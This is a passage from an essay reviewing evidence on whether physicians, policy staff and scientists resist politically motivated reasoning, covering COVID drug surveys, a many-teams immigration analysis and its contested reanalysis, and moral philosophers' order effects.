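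On average, each step toward the conservative end of the scale moved physicians' answers by 0.129 standard deviations and laypeople's by 0.204. The physicians were therefore less polarized, but training had not moderated everyone's views. Liberal and moderate physicians largely agreed, while conservative physicians often differed from the moderates as much as conservative laypeople did.

Conservative physicians were about five times as likely as their colleagues to choose hydroxychloroquine for the hypothetical patient. Levin and colleagues also report the gap as a Cohen's h of 0.37, a measure that compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

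h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

A fivefold difference with an h of 0.37 implies that roughly 10% of conservative physicians chose the drug, compared with 2% of the others. The gap would matter to a patient, but about nine in ten conservative physicians still made the same choice as most of their colleagues.

Ivermectin was an exception. According to a news release from UPMC, the medical center where some of the researchers work, conservative laypeople viewed the drug more favorably than other laypeople did, but conservative physicians viewed it no more favorably than other physicians did. Since conservatives had promoted both drugs, party loyalty alone cannot explain why physicians split over only one of them.

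Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin followed local politics. The Hill's *Study shows political affiliation drove use of ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine* reports that in the second half of 2020, hydroxychloroquine prescriptions were 150% higher in the most Republican counties than in the least Republican ones. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that ivermectin prescribing in the most Republican counties in December 2020 was 964% above the overall level for 2019. Two comparison drugs that nobody was promoting for COVID-19 showed no such pattern. Prescription records cannot separate doctors' beliefs from patients' requests. Since critical care physicians did not divide over ivermectin, the pattern for that drug may reflect patients' wishes or the views of other kinds of doctors.

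The agreement between liberal and moderate physicians does not prove that liberals reasoned better. The evidence on hydroxychloroquine supported the liberal position, so a liberal physician could reach the right answer through either good judgment or political loyalty. A fairer test would include a treatment that liberals had promoted and trials had found ineffective.

Conservative physicians may also identify less with their profession's consensus. *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* (2025) used an AI model to classify 1,592 statements from six American medical organizations. About a third had a political leaning, and 97.5% of those leaned liberal. A conservative who distrusts these organizations on policy might also discount their advice on drugs. That would be a mistake if the advice is sound, but it could come from general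 distrust of the source rather than a wish to defend a particular drug.

### Different news and different readings

Levin and colleagues looked for two causes of polarization. People with different politics might receive different information, or they might interpret the same information differently.

To examine the first possibility, the researchers asked people which cable news channel they preferred. Conservatives were much more likely to choose Fox News, and this preference predicted eight of the outcomes even among people with the same ideology. When the researchers added channel preference to their statistical model for those outcomes, the estimated effect of ideology fell by an average of 28%. They caution that watching Fox News might have changed people's beliefs, or its viewers might have held those beliefs anyway.

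The remaining 72% could reflect colleagues, websites or earlier training as well as biased interpretation of evidence, so it does not measure biased reasoning either. Physicians of different politics reported following scientific research in similar ways, but they may not have read the same papers. A specialist's choice of television channel is still a surprising predictor of beliefs about a drug, since physicians have much better sources.

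To examine the second possibility, the researchers included an experiment in both surveys. Participants read about the TOGETHER trial, a large randomized trial that found no evidence that ivermectin worked against COVID-19. Physicians read a shortened scientific abstract, and laypeople read a summary written like a news story. The researchers randomly varied whether the text called the drug ivermectin or "GL-22". Participants then used five-point scales to rate how informative the study was, how rigorous its methods were and how likely its authors were to be biased.

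The researchers wanted to know whether the drug's name made ideology matter more:

effect of the name = (link between ideology and rating for "ivermectin") − (the same link for "GL-22")

In a combined analysis of physicians and laypeople, knowing which drug had failed strengthened the link between conservatism and lower ratings of the same trial on all three measures (p < 0.001 for each).

The results for physicians alone were inconclusive. The estimated effects were smaller than among laypeople, but chance could easily explain that difference. Even if all 410 physicians took part, only about 205 would have read each version. With groups of that size, chance could change the difference between the two correlations by about 0.19 in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias.

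Jeremy Kahn (not Dan Kahan), the study's senior author, said in the UPMC release that physicians "have biases that are driven by their political ideology". According to the same release, the study cannot support this claim about how physicians evaluated the ivermectin evidence. The study does show that their beliefs about several treatments were polarized, but polarization alone is not bias.

Even the combined result has a possible explanation other than group loyalty. Naming the drug reminds readers of what they have heard about it. Someone who had seen favorable reports on ivermectin might suspect that a trial with the opposite result was flawed. That would be confirmation bias or, if the earlier reports were reliable, reasonable doubt. The experiment could have better distinguished these explanations from group loyalty by also changing what the drug's success would mean politically, as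 the geoengineering experiment did for global warming.

### A new disease with little feedback

The physicians' split is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that experts resist identity-protective cognition within their own field. The court judges in the 2016 experiment disagreed about climate change, which was outside their work. Critical care physicians are trained to choose drugs for severely ill patients, and their beliefs about that choice still followed their politics.

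A defender of the theory can reply that COVID-19 was a new disease. Situation sense depends on remembered cases, and in April 2020 no physician had many. The work also lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition, because a physician sees whether a patient lives or dies but not what would have happened with a different drug.

Suppose 30% of patients die without a drug and 27% die with it. A trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A physician who gave the drug to 50 patients would learn almost nothing about whether it worked, but might remember a few dramatic recoveries. With so little to learn from experience, physicians might have relied on what their political side was saying.

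This defense is strongest for the first months of the pandemic, but most of the survey's data come from March and April 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration revoked its emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine on June 15, 2020, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Predicting ivermectin and hydroxychloquine use by political affiliation* (2022). Levin and colleagues found no significant change over time in answers to the questions they asked more than once, although their sample may have been too small to reveal a modest one. If a lack of evidence was the main cause of the split, the split should have narrowed as trials reported results.

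The argument about feedback would also apply to diseases that physicians have treated for decades, because individual physicians cannot learn from their own patients whether most drugs slightly reduce deaths. They depend on trials, which they are used to reading. Although COVID-19 was a new disease, the evidence on hydroxychloroquine by 2022 fit a pattern that every specialist should know, in which a drug looks promising in small early studies and then fails in larger ones.

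The defender could answer that prototypes for a disease take longer than two years to form, and that reading a trial well partly depends on knowing the disease. This might be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could attribute almost any political split among experts to missing prototypes. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide how familiar a problem is before they see the results. They could ask critical care physicians about an old drug for a common infection and randomly vary which party's politicians had promoted it. If physicians resisted the bias with the old drug but not with a drug for a new disease, that would support the defense.

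The physicians in Levin's study also faced a more political question than the judges had. A person's view of hydroxychloroquine, like their view of climate change, had become a sign of political loyalty. Training might help people ignore who is involved in a case but offer little protection when the professional question is political.

### Party and ordinary medical care

In late 2015, political scientist Eitan Hersh and psychiatrist Matthew Goldenberg tested whether politics affects how primary care physicians handle familiar medical matters, which lack the novelty of COVID-19. They matched more than 20,000 physicians to voter registration records, so they did not have to ask about party (Infectious Disease News, *Physicians’ Political Beliefs May Impact Patient Care*, 2016). They invited 1,529 to take part, and about 20% responded. The main results are based on 231 to 233 of the respondents.

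Each physician read nine short descriptions of new patients and rated how serious each problem was and how likely they would be to respond in various ways. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about problems such as alcohol abuse, depression and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. They differed greatly on marijuana, guns and abortion. Neergaard (2016), in *Survey*, gives these differences:

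| Patient | Response | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who has had two abortions | Discourage future abortions | Republicans twice as likely |
| Woman who has had two abortions | Discuss mental health aspects of abortion | Republicans 35% more likely |
| Man who uses marijuana three times a week | Discuss legal risks | Republicans 64% more likely |
| Man who uses marijuana three times a week | Urge him to cut back | Republicans 47% more likely |
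| Parent of small children who keeps guns | Urge them not to store guns at home | Democrats 66% more likely |

Democratic and Republican physicians gave similar answers about alcohol and helmets, so it is unlikely that one party's physicians are more cautious about everything. Hersh and Goldenberg deliberately included Democrats and Republicans from the same practices, which reduces the chance that the physicians differed because they saw different kinds of patients.

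However, many of these responses depend on values. Medical evidence cannot settle whether a physician should discourage future abortions. On guns, Republican physicians were more likely to ask about safe storage, which is also part of the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice. Hersh and Goldenberg acknowledge that they do not know what caused the differences. Their results show that patients may hear different advice depending on their physician's party, but do not show that either group misread evidence to protect its side.

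Insurance records show party differences in more routine care. *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* (Gelfand, 2025) describes research by Woojin Kim, a political economist at Stanford, who studied claims to Medicare, the American public insurance program for people aged 65 and older. Kim used campaign donations to identify the party of about 309,000 physicians. Republican and Democratic physicians billed similar amounts per patient in 1999, but by 2019 Republicans were billing about 13% more, or $70 per patient a year. The difference remained when Kim compared physicians in the same area and specialty who treated the same conditions.

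Among physicians in recent cohorts, Republicans were more likely to prescribe chemotherapy in the last two weeks of a cancer patient's life. This difference could again reflect values, because physicians may disagree about how much suffering a small chance of longer life is worth. Republican physicians also provided more treatments that clinical guidelines advise against because they do little good, and that difference is harder to defend as a matter of values.

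Kim's results weaken the argument that physicians divide along party lines only over new diseases. But they do not show identity-protective cognition, because no one varied the political meaning of a treatment. Republican physicians tend to put more weight on a physician's independence and less on guidelines, which could produce the gap even if they had no concern for their party. Younger Republican and Democratic physicians are also more likely than older ones to have attended different medical schools. If those schools teach different habits, professional training may be creating part of the gap that, according to the theory, it should prevent.

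Physicians show no partisan split in some familiar decisions. Harvard Medical School reports that Anupam Jena and colleagues found no link between physicians' party affiliation and their treatment of terminally ill patients. *Do Democrat and Republican doctors treat patients differently* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that physicians within the same hospital spent similar amounts, whether they had donated to Democrats, Republicans or neither. They were also equally likely to use life support and to refer patients to hospice. Kim's finding about late chemotherapy is compatible with these results because it concerned a narrower decision and was specific to recent cohorts. A hospital's routines and the presence of colleagues might also lead its physicians to make similar decisions, whatever their politics.

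### The same numbers about skin cream and the minimum wage

Policy staff advise governments on politically charged questions, and many organizations require them to be impartial. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested 2,878 employees of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which then managed British foreign aid. The experiment used the same kind of table as the gun-control study. One version showed whether people's rashes got better after using a skin cream, and the other showed whether the poorest 40% earned more after local governments raised the minimum wage.

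The numbers were the same in both:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Share with good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream or raised the wage | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The staff did not see the last column. The percentages show that good outcomes were more common without the cream or the wage increase, but a quick look could suggest that it worked, since 223 is the largest number in the table. For some participants, the researchers swapped the labels "good" and "bad", so the correct answer was that it worked.

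The share of staff who answered correctly fell from 65% with the skin cream label to 45% with the minimum wage label, which is worse than guessing. Banuri and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of ideological bias. But such a bias should help people when the result suits them and hurt them when it doesn't, so its effects should roughly cancel when averaged over both versions. The minimum wage problem also had a longer and more complicated introduction, which may explain part of the drop.

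The staff's own views provide better evidence. They placed themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive to work. When the table showed that a higher minimum wage reduced the incomes of the poor, those most in favor of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When it showed the opposite, those most in favor of larger differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly.

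Each step on the scale changed the chance of a correct answer by about 1.5 percentage points, so two people at opposite ends, nine steps apart, would on average be 13 or 14 points more accurate when the result suited them. Two people four steps apart would gain about 6 points. The corresponding advantage for the public was 9.3 points in the American replication by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand. The topics and scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but nothing here suggests that policy staff resist this bias nearly as well as court judges did.

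The policy staff had ample reasoning ability, averaging about 1.75 correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with 1.23 for the sample of state court judges. Those with degrees in economics were about 7 points more accurate overall, but the minimum wage label reduced their accuracy about as much as it did everyone else's. Working on poverty did not help either. Training seems to have made the economists better at reading tables but no less sensitive to the subject.

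It is less clear that the bias protected a group. Banuri and colleagues call it confirmation bias, and they measured opinions about inequality rather than membership in a party or culture. That distinction can affect the findings. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 adults a similar problem about gun control. People who were good with numbers reasoned selectively when classified by their prior attitudes, but not when classified by political identity. The aid staff may likewise have been defending their existing beliefs about wages.

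A defender of domain-specific immunity could also question whether the task was within the staff's expertise. Staff work with policy evaluations, but these normally report the percentages. When fewer than half of a group can read a table correctly, they are not recognizing a familiar pattern. Yu and Opfer found that people were much more accurate when the data appeared on number lines instead of in tables, whether or not the subject was political. A better test of expertise would give policy staff a report in the form they use at work and vary only its conclusion.

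Discussion may help with problems that have a clear answer. Banuri and colleagues gave the table to 81 British aid economists at a staff retreat, first individually and then in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12% when they worked together, perhaps because one partner could show the other the correct calculation. But they were also seeing the problem for the second time, and no comparison group repeated it alone.

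Learning about a bias may also reduce it. Banuri and colleagues cite research by Pope, Price and Wolfers, who found that racial bias among professional basketball referees disappeared after news coverage of an earlier study documenting it. This fits the suggestion that vigilance protects court judges from political influence. People accuse aid staff and physicians of political bias less often than judges, so they may have had less reason to guard against it.

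## Scientists judging studies and analysing shared data

Physicians and policy staff mostly rely on other people's research. If scientists let group loyalty affect how they conduct and review that research, even an impartial physician would be working from slanted evidence.

### Surveys about climate change

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2015) surveyed three groups about global warming: the American public, scientists who publish on energy technologies, and policy advisers in Congress. Beliefs followed ideology in all three, but the scientists were less polarized than the public or the advisers over whether the planet was warming.

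In the same year, Carlton and colleagues surveyed nearly 700 scientists from many fields at the Big Ten universities, which are large and mostly Midwestern. NCSE's *Polling scientists on climate change* reports that 93.6% of them thought temperatures had risen above pre-1800 levels, and about 92% believed in human-caused climate change. Many prominent skeptics of climate science had been physicists, but van Hoose's *Purdue study* reports that the physicists and chemists surveyed accepted climate change about as often as the other scientists.

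These surveys show that most scientists agree, but not that they reason without bias. One reason is that scientists know more than the public, and strong evidence can hide a large bias. Suppose a scientist who dislikes environmental regulation starts at odds of 0.1 to 1 that humans are warming the planet, then reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If he weighs it correctly, he ends at 100 to 1. If his politics lead him to treat the ratio as 100, he still ends at 10 to 1 and gives the same survey answer.

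Shared politics could also produce agreement. American university scientists are mostly left of center, so most of their friends would welcome the scientific consensus. High overall agreement can even hide sharp polarization. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the scientists in Carlton's survey were conservative, and all of the 8% who doubted human influence came from that tenth, then four in five conservative scientists would be doubters. Carlton and colleagues did find that the doubters had different political and cultural values from the rest, and also disagreed with them about basic facts, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. The doubters' values may have led them to reject those facts, or they may have learned different things, but we cannot tell which from a survey.

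### Rating studies with welcome and unwelcome results

Koehler's 1993 article, which Kahan cited as a reason for caution about scientists, describes two experiments that kept the evidence the same and changed only its conclusion. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, explains that Koehler gave graduate students in science weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues and then asked them to rate studies of low or high quality. The students gave better ratings to studies that agreed with their new beliefs, especially if the beliefs were strong. Because the issues were made up, no group had a position on them, so this was confirmation bias and not identity-protective cognition.

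For the other experiment, Koehler wrote to members of parapsychological and skeptical organizations. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the article, he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74) and 30% of the skeptics (about 39) replied. Each read a report of a well or badly designed telepathy experiment. The report gave a positive or negative result, though some parapsychologists received a version with no results. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that supported their side. The skeptics did so somewhat more, but with so few replies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

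These people had a group to protect as well as a belief to confirm, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Some of what they did may not even have been a mistake. Suppose a skeptic is certain that telepathy does not exist and thinks that one in five telepathy experiments has a hidden flaw. Flawed experiments give a positive result half the time, and sound ones do so 5% of the time by chance. After a positive result, the skeptic should think the probability of a flaw is

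(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%

A surprising result gives a skeptic good reason to be more suspicious, but only of flaws that the report doesn't reveal. It is no reason to think less of a randomization method that the report describes in full.

MacCoun offers another defense of unequal treatment, which is that some errors are worse than others. If a reviewer thinks accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, she should accept the claim only when she is at least 90% sure of it (9 ÷ (9 + 1)). This can justify rejecting a paper that another reviewer would accept, but it cannot justify a different estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

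Neither defense applies to selective checking for mistakes. In a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, specialists in behavior modification reviewed versions of a manuscript with the same methods and different results. They rated the methods more favorably when the results supported their own school of thought. The manuscript also contained an unintended typographical mistake, which reviewers were more likely to notice when they disliked the results. An experiment on applicants for research jobs at a large economic organization found a similar tendency in how people check their own code. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch a coding error if it gave them an unexpected result.

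Expertise does not seem to remove the influence of prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) compared psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) with undergraduates. The scientists were better at recognizing weak experimental results, but their beliefs about the hypothesis influenced their ratings more than the undergraduates' beliefs did. Because the scientists were doing work they had trained for, this result counts against the idea that experts are immune to confirmation bias in their own field. Kahan and colleagues' hypothesis, however, concerns only bias that protects a group.

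Two experiments have tested whether a study's political implications affect how researchers rate it. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes the earlier one, which Abramowitz and colleagues published in 1975. Psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had better psychological well-being than other students, and in the other they had worse. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when the activists had better well-being. In the later experiment, Finseraas and colleagues (2022) gave Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between the majority and minorities. The researchers rated the same research design as better when the study's conclusion had left-liberal implications.

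This is the closest evidence of an identity effect in scientists, and it counts against the idea that professional training makes them neutral reviewers. But left-leaning psychologists might already have believed that activists were well adjusted, and so have been defending that belief rather than their politics. Borjas and Breznau also mention no comparison with lay people in either experiment, so we can't tell whether scientists resist the bias better than the public, as court judges did. To separate the effects of prior beliefs and political preferences, researchers need to study people whose prior beliefs don't match their politics.

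### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Borjas and Breznau found such people in a project that Breznau had helped to organize for another purpose. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs, such as health care, pensions and housing. The teams first reproduced a well-known study of 17 European countries that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as they thought best.

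Before they saw any data, the researchers rated whether their country should toughen or relax its immigration laws, on a scale from 0 (toughen) to 6 (relax). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one chose 1 or 2. They counted two mixed teams as pro-immigration because supporters were the majority, and the remaining teams as moderate.

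The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. Each model gave an estimate of how much support for social programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates showed support falling by 7 points or more, and another tenth showed it rising by 5 points or more. The results by type of team were as follows:

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
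|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate, in points | −1.9 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average referee score, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages are in the order we would expect if the researchers' views had influenced their results, but they are close together. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from about 3 points to 8.5 (±6). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

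If that gap is real, confirmation bias probably does not explain it, and the researchers would have been moving toward the answer they wanted rather than the one they expected. They had also said whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programs, and this expectation was almost uncorrelated with their views on immigration (−0.08), according to Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). Adjusting for the expectation left the gap at 8.4 points, and the expectation itself had no clear effect on the estimates.

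It is less obvious which answer the researchers wanted. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programs as a sign of social cohesion, so a positive estimate makes immigration look good. But a reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the study, points out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. They would welcome a negative estimate. This objection probably applies to few of the researchers, most of whom were sociologists or political scientists, but it shows how much the test depends on guessing each person's preferences.

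### How the choice of model could carry a preference

All of the teams had the same data, so their views could affect the estimates only through decisions about how to analyze it. Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five of these decisions:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programs into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by how many arrive each year
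- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

No single choice explained much of the gap. For example, about a quarter of the models from both pro- and anti-immigration teams included every country. Combinations of choices mattered more. The teams used 58 of these, and Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each. Pro-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with higher averages than anti-immigration teams did. This difference accounted for 5.8 points of the 8.5-point gap, or 68%. With a different measure of the teams' views, the share was 54%.

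These percentages may be too high. With 58 combinations and only 71 teams, a team may have been the only one to use a particular combination. The combination's average would then be that team's own average, and the calculation would attribute the team's whole result to its choice of model, whatever the actual cause.

The same reasoning explains why Breznau and his earlier co-authors concluded that researchers' characteristics did not account for the results. They compared teams with different views after adjusting for the teams' choice of models. If a team's views affect its estimate through its choice of model, this adjustment removes the effect they were looking for.

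A researcher could arrive at a favorable model without intending to mislead. Borjas and Breznau suggest that people may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story. Suppose there is no real effect and each model has a 5% chance of giving a significant result in the direction a researcher likes. If she tries 12 models, the number the median team submitted, her chance of finding at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Models of the same data tend to give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The project did not record which models the teams tried and discarded, so nobody can check whether this happened.

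The teams' results also differed partly because they asked different questions. Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the data contained several measures of immigration and six of support for social programs. A team that studied pensions and one that studied unemployment benefits were testing different hypotheses, so both could have been right.

Four or five other researchers in the project also refereed each research design, without knowing whose it was or what result it had given. Designs from moderate teams scored highest. After adjustment for the teams' skills and disciplines, pro-immigration teams scored about 0.65 standard deviations below moderate ones and anti-immigration teams about 0.44 below, though the second difference was only marginally significant.

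The organizers assigned referees at random, so every team got a similar mix. Borjas and Breznau say this kept referee bias from affecting the comparison, but random assignment does not cancel a preference that most referees share. Political favoritism is an unlikely explanation for the scores, because most of the researchers favored immigration and pro-immigration teams scored lowest. A preference for conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no effect, is more likely. An unusual design can be the better one, so low scores do not prove that the teams with strong views did worse research.

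### Four missing teams

Within months, the German sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenged the main result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the published numbers but traced them to what they call a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau had coded academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect of the teams' views was no longer statistically significant.

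To see how an analysis can exclude a team without deleting it, it helps to know why disciplines matter here. Imagine four anti-immigration and four pro-immigration teams from two fields:

| | Field A | Field B | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 3 teams, estimate +2 | 1 team, estimate −6 | 0 |
| Pro-immigration | 1 team, estimate +6 | 3 teams, estimate −2 | 0 |

The overall averages are the same, but within each field, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 4 points higher. Adjusting for field reveals this difference because it compares teams only with others in the same field. Now suppose a ninth team is the only one from Field C. Its estimate doesn't affect the result, because its field has no other team to compare it with.

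According to the blog post on the reanalysis, Borjas and Breznau's categories left four real teams in this position. The post also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's broader objection that effects rarely appear only after adjustment, and that when they do, the cause is often a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau gave reasons for adjusting for discipline, such as differences in training, but Auspurg and Brüderl do not think those reasons explain why discipline would hide the effect of the teams' views.

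Auspurg and Brüderl also objected to how Borjas and Breznau had constructed and weighted the estimates, which differed from the approach in the 2022 article on the same data. Using the 2022 approach also made the effect indistinguishable from zero. The effect was significant in only three of the 84 models Auspurg and Brüderl estimated: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

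In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no need to correct their conclusions. Their original supplement partly supports them. When they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, which should leave fewer teams without a comparison, the gap fell from 8.5 points to 6.8 but remained significant. They had also run 883 models of their own and found an effect in 88% of them, although they used a looser standard of significance than usual.

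Counting models cannot settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to count. If most of the 883 models share one questionable decision, their agreement is weak evidence. In a separate debate, Auspurg argued that a few well-justified models test a result better than a huge number of mechanical ones (LMU Munich, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers often disagree about which models are justified.

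A finding that depends on how the analysis treats four teams is not secure, whether or not "error" is the right word. But Auspurg and Brüderl have not shown that the teams' views had no effect. Borjas and Breznau's supplement puts the unadjusted gap at about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one larger than Borjas and Breznau reported. With only nine anti-immigration teams, no choice of model is likely to give a precise answer.

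Even the original analysis left most of the variation in the teams' estimates unexplained, with their views, disciplines, skills and experience together accounting for about 7%. Researchers also disagree a good deal when politics is not involved. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, describes a project in which 70 teams analyzed the same brain scans. No two teams prepared the data the same way, and their conclusions varied as a result.

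### Review, replication and opposed co-authors

Individual scientists do not have to be neutral if their institutions catch their biases. The reviewers in the experiments by Abramowitz and Finseraas could not have favored a conclusion without knowing it. A journal can prevent this bias by asking reviewers to judge a study's design before they see its results. Reviewers can also counter the bias themselves. MacCoun describes a 1985 experiment by Lord and colleagues in which asking people how they would have rated the study if it had come out the other way eliminated the bias, while telling them to be unbiased did not help.

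Hiding the results from referees does less to prevent bias in the analysis itself. The referees in Breznau's project did not see the results, yet when Borjas and Breznau gave more weight to the designs that referees liked, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 9.0 points instead of 8.5. If the original finding is correct, this kind of review did not filter out the bias. Ordinary journal review does not seem to prevent selective analysis either. In *Methods matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes studied p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result is statistically significant) in economics. They found no evidence that revising papers in response to reviewers reduced it, or that the top five journals had less of it.

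Another safeguard is to make researchers commit to an analysis in advance. The teams in Breznau's project registered their plans, but many plans were too vague to cover all the models the teams eventually ran. Vague plans leave room for the kind of search that registration is supposed to prevent.

Replication worked better than peer review, which had not prevented the result's publication. Borjas and Breznau had published their data and code, so Auspurg and Brüderl could reproduce the result and find out what it depended on. But people who check other researchers' work also have to choose models, and may be biased too. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) observe that Auspurg and Brüderl have reexamined more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This may only mean that Auspurg and Brüderl choose studies that already look doubtful, and it is not evidence about whether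 the analysis left out four teams.

Combining many researchers' results can also reduce bias, as long as their views differ. Suppose Borjas and Breznau's original estimates were right, so that pro-immigration teams came out 2.7 points above moderate ones and anti-immigration teams 5.7 points below. The average across all 71 teams would then be off by

(31 × 2.7 − 9 × 5.7) ÷ 71 = 0.5 points

If every team had been pro-immigration, the average would have been off by the full 2.7 points, and adding more teams would not have helped. Producing more studies therefore does little to correct bias in a field where nearly everyone has the same politics. Adding reviewers and replicators also does little if they all prefer the same answer.

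Borjas and Breznau's study provides very little evidence for putting opponents on the same team, even if the original finding is correct. Only two of the three-person teams combined one opponent of immigration with two strong supporters, which is far too few to show whether mixed teams are less biased. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of views in universities, nevertheless argues that the study provides "substantial evidence" for such collaborations.

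Borjas and Breznau's own partnership somewhat resembled such a team, because Breznau had helped write the 2022 article that their finding contradicted, so he had a reason to look for mistakes. It still took two outsiders to show how much the result depended on four teams.

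## Value questions and expert judges of AI debates

Value questions depend on what is good, fair or worth wanting, and no fact or accepted professional rule settles them. Examples are how many refugees a country should admit and whether a dying patient may ask a doctor for a lethal drug. In contrast, a court judge deciding whether water containers are "debris" or a physician deciding whether a drug trial was sound can rely on standards that their colleagues accept.

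Situation sense should give experts little protection against identity-protective cognition on value questions, because it depends on a profession's agreement about which features of a case matter. No profession has agreed, for example, on how to weigh a refugee's need against the wishes of people who already live in a country.

### What bias means when values are the question

Value questions also make bias harder to define. In the protest experiment, jurors who let the protesters' cause affect their findings broke the rule they were supposed to apply. But a Catholic who opposes assisted dying because her church teaches that life is sacred breaks no rule, and neither does a libertarian who supports it because he thinks people own their bodies. Both reason from a premise that came with a group identity, and if that counts as bias, nearly everyone who has values is biased.

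A narrower definition is more useful. A verdict on a value question is biased to the extent that it would change if only the side associated with an argument changed. For one person and one argument, this is

bias = P(accepts it when her own side makes it) − P(accepts it when the other side makes it)

where P stands for probability. Averaged over people from opposed groups, it is the identity effect of the earlier experiments, with arguments in place of litigants. The Catholic may reject every argument for assisted dying and still show no bias, as long as she would reject the same arguments from a bishop.

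*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses an experiment that works the same way. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not matter. This kind of test can therefore detect bias even when the right answer is unknown.

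The definition misses some cases. Someone who took all her values from her friends in order to be liked would pass the test if she applied them consistently. The test can also give a false positive when an argument includes facts that the reader can't check. If a party has often exaggerated the costs of immigration, seeing its name on a new estimate is a good reason to doubt it. The cleanest test would use arguments with no disputed facts. It would also need many readers or many arguments, because a reader can have only one first reaction to each argument.

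### Moral philosophers and irrelevant details

Moral philosophy is the profession most likely to train people for value questions. The best-known experiments on philosophers changed the order or wording of moral problems. They show whether training in ethics keeps moral judgments steady when irrelevant details change. They do not measure identity effects, because the changes did not favor any political group.

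*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) used several kinds of moral problem, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. The table gives the share of participants who rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

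| Group | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first usually condemned it and then judged Switch just as harshly. Those who saw Switch first were more lenient toward it, but many still condemned Push. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else, and the somewhat larger shift among the ethicists could be due to chance.

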